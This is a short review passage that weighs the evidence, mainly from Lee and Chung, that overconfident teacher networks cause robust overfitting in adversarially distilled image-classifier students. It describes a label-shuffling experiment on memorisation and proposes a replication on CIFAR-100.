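The evidence that overconfident teachers cause overfitting comes mainly from two papers, both by Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung of KAIST. Lee is also the first author of IGDM, which SAAD builds on. No other group seems to have replicated the link between a teacher's entropy and its student's robustness, though both papers are recent.

Other groups have confirmed the problem the theory tries to explain. Zi and colleagues first saw students get worse as teachers got stronger, Huang and colleagues found that stronger teachers did not consistently help with ARD and RSLAD, and Wang and colleagues found RSLAD weakest with their largest teacher. None of them measured how confident the teachers were, so network size could explain their results equally well.

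Lee and Chung's second paper tests the mechanism further by shuffling the labels of the images that no ResNet-18 could learn robustly and leaving the other labels correct. A ResNet-18 trained on this data with ordinary adversarial training still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled training images, and its robust test accuracy followed the same course as with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images severely lowered test accuracy.

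Correct labels on the unlearnable images were no more useful than random ones, which supports the claim that networks memorise those images. The result also suggests that a teacher's mistakes on them would matter little. But the test involved no teacher, so it cannot show that an unsure teacher prevents the memorising.

Another group could easily test the entropy criterion. Lee and Chung have published their code and the 19 teachers are public, so most of the work would be distilling a student from each teacher. The correlation above 0.9 comes from CIFAR-10 alone, so repeating the experiment on CIFAR-100 with a different student architecture would test both the result and how far it generalises.
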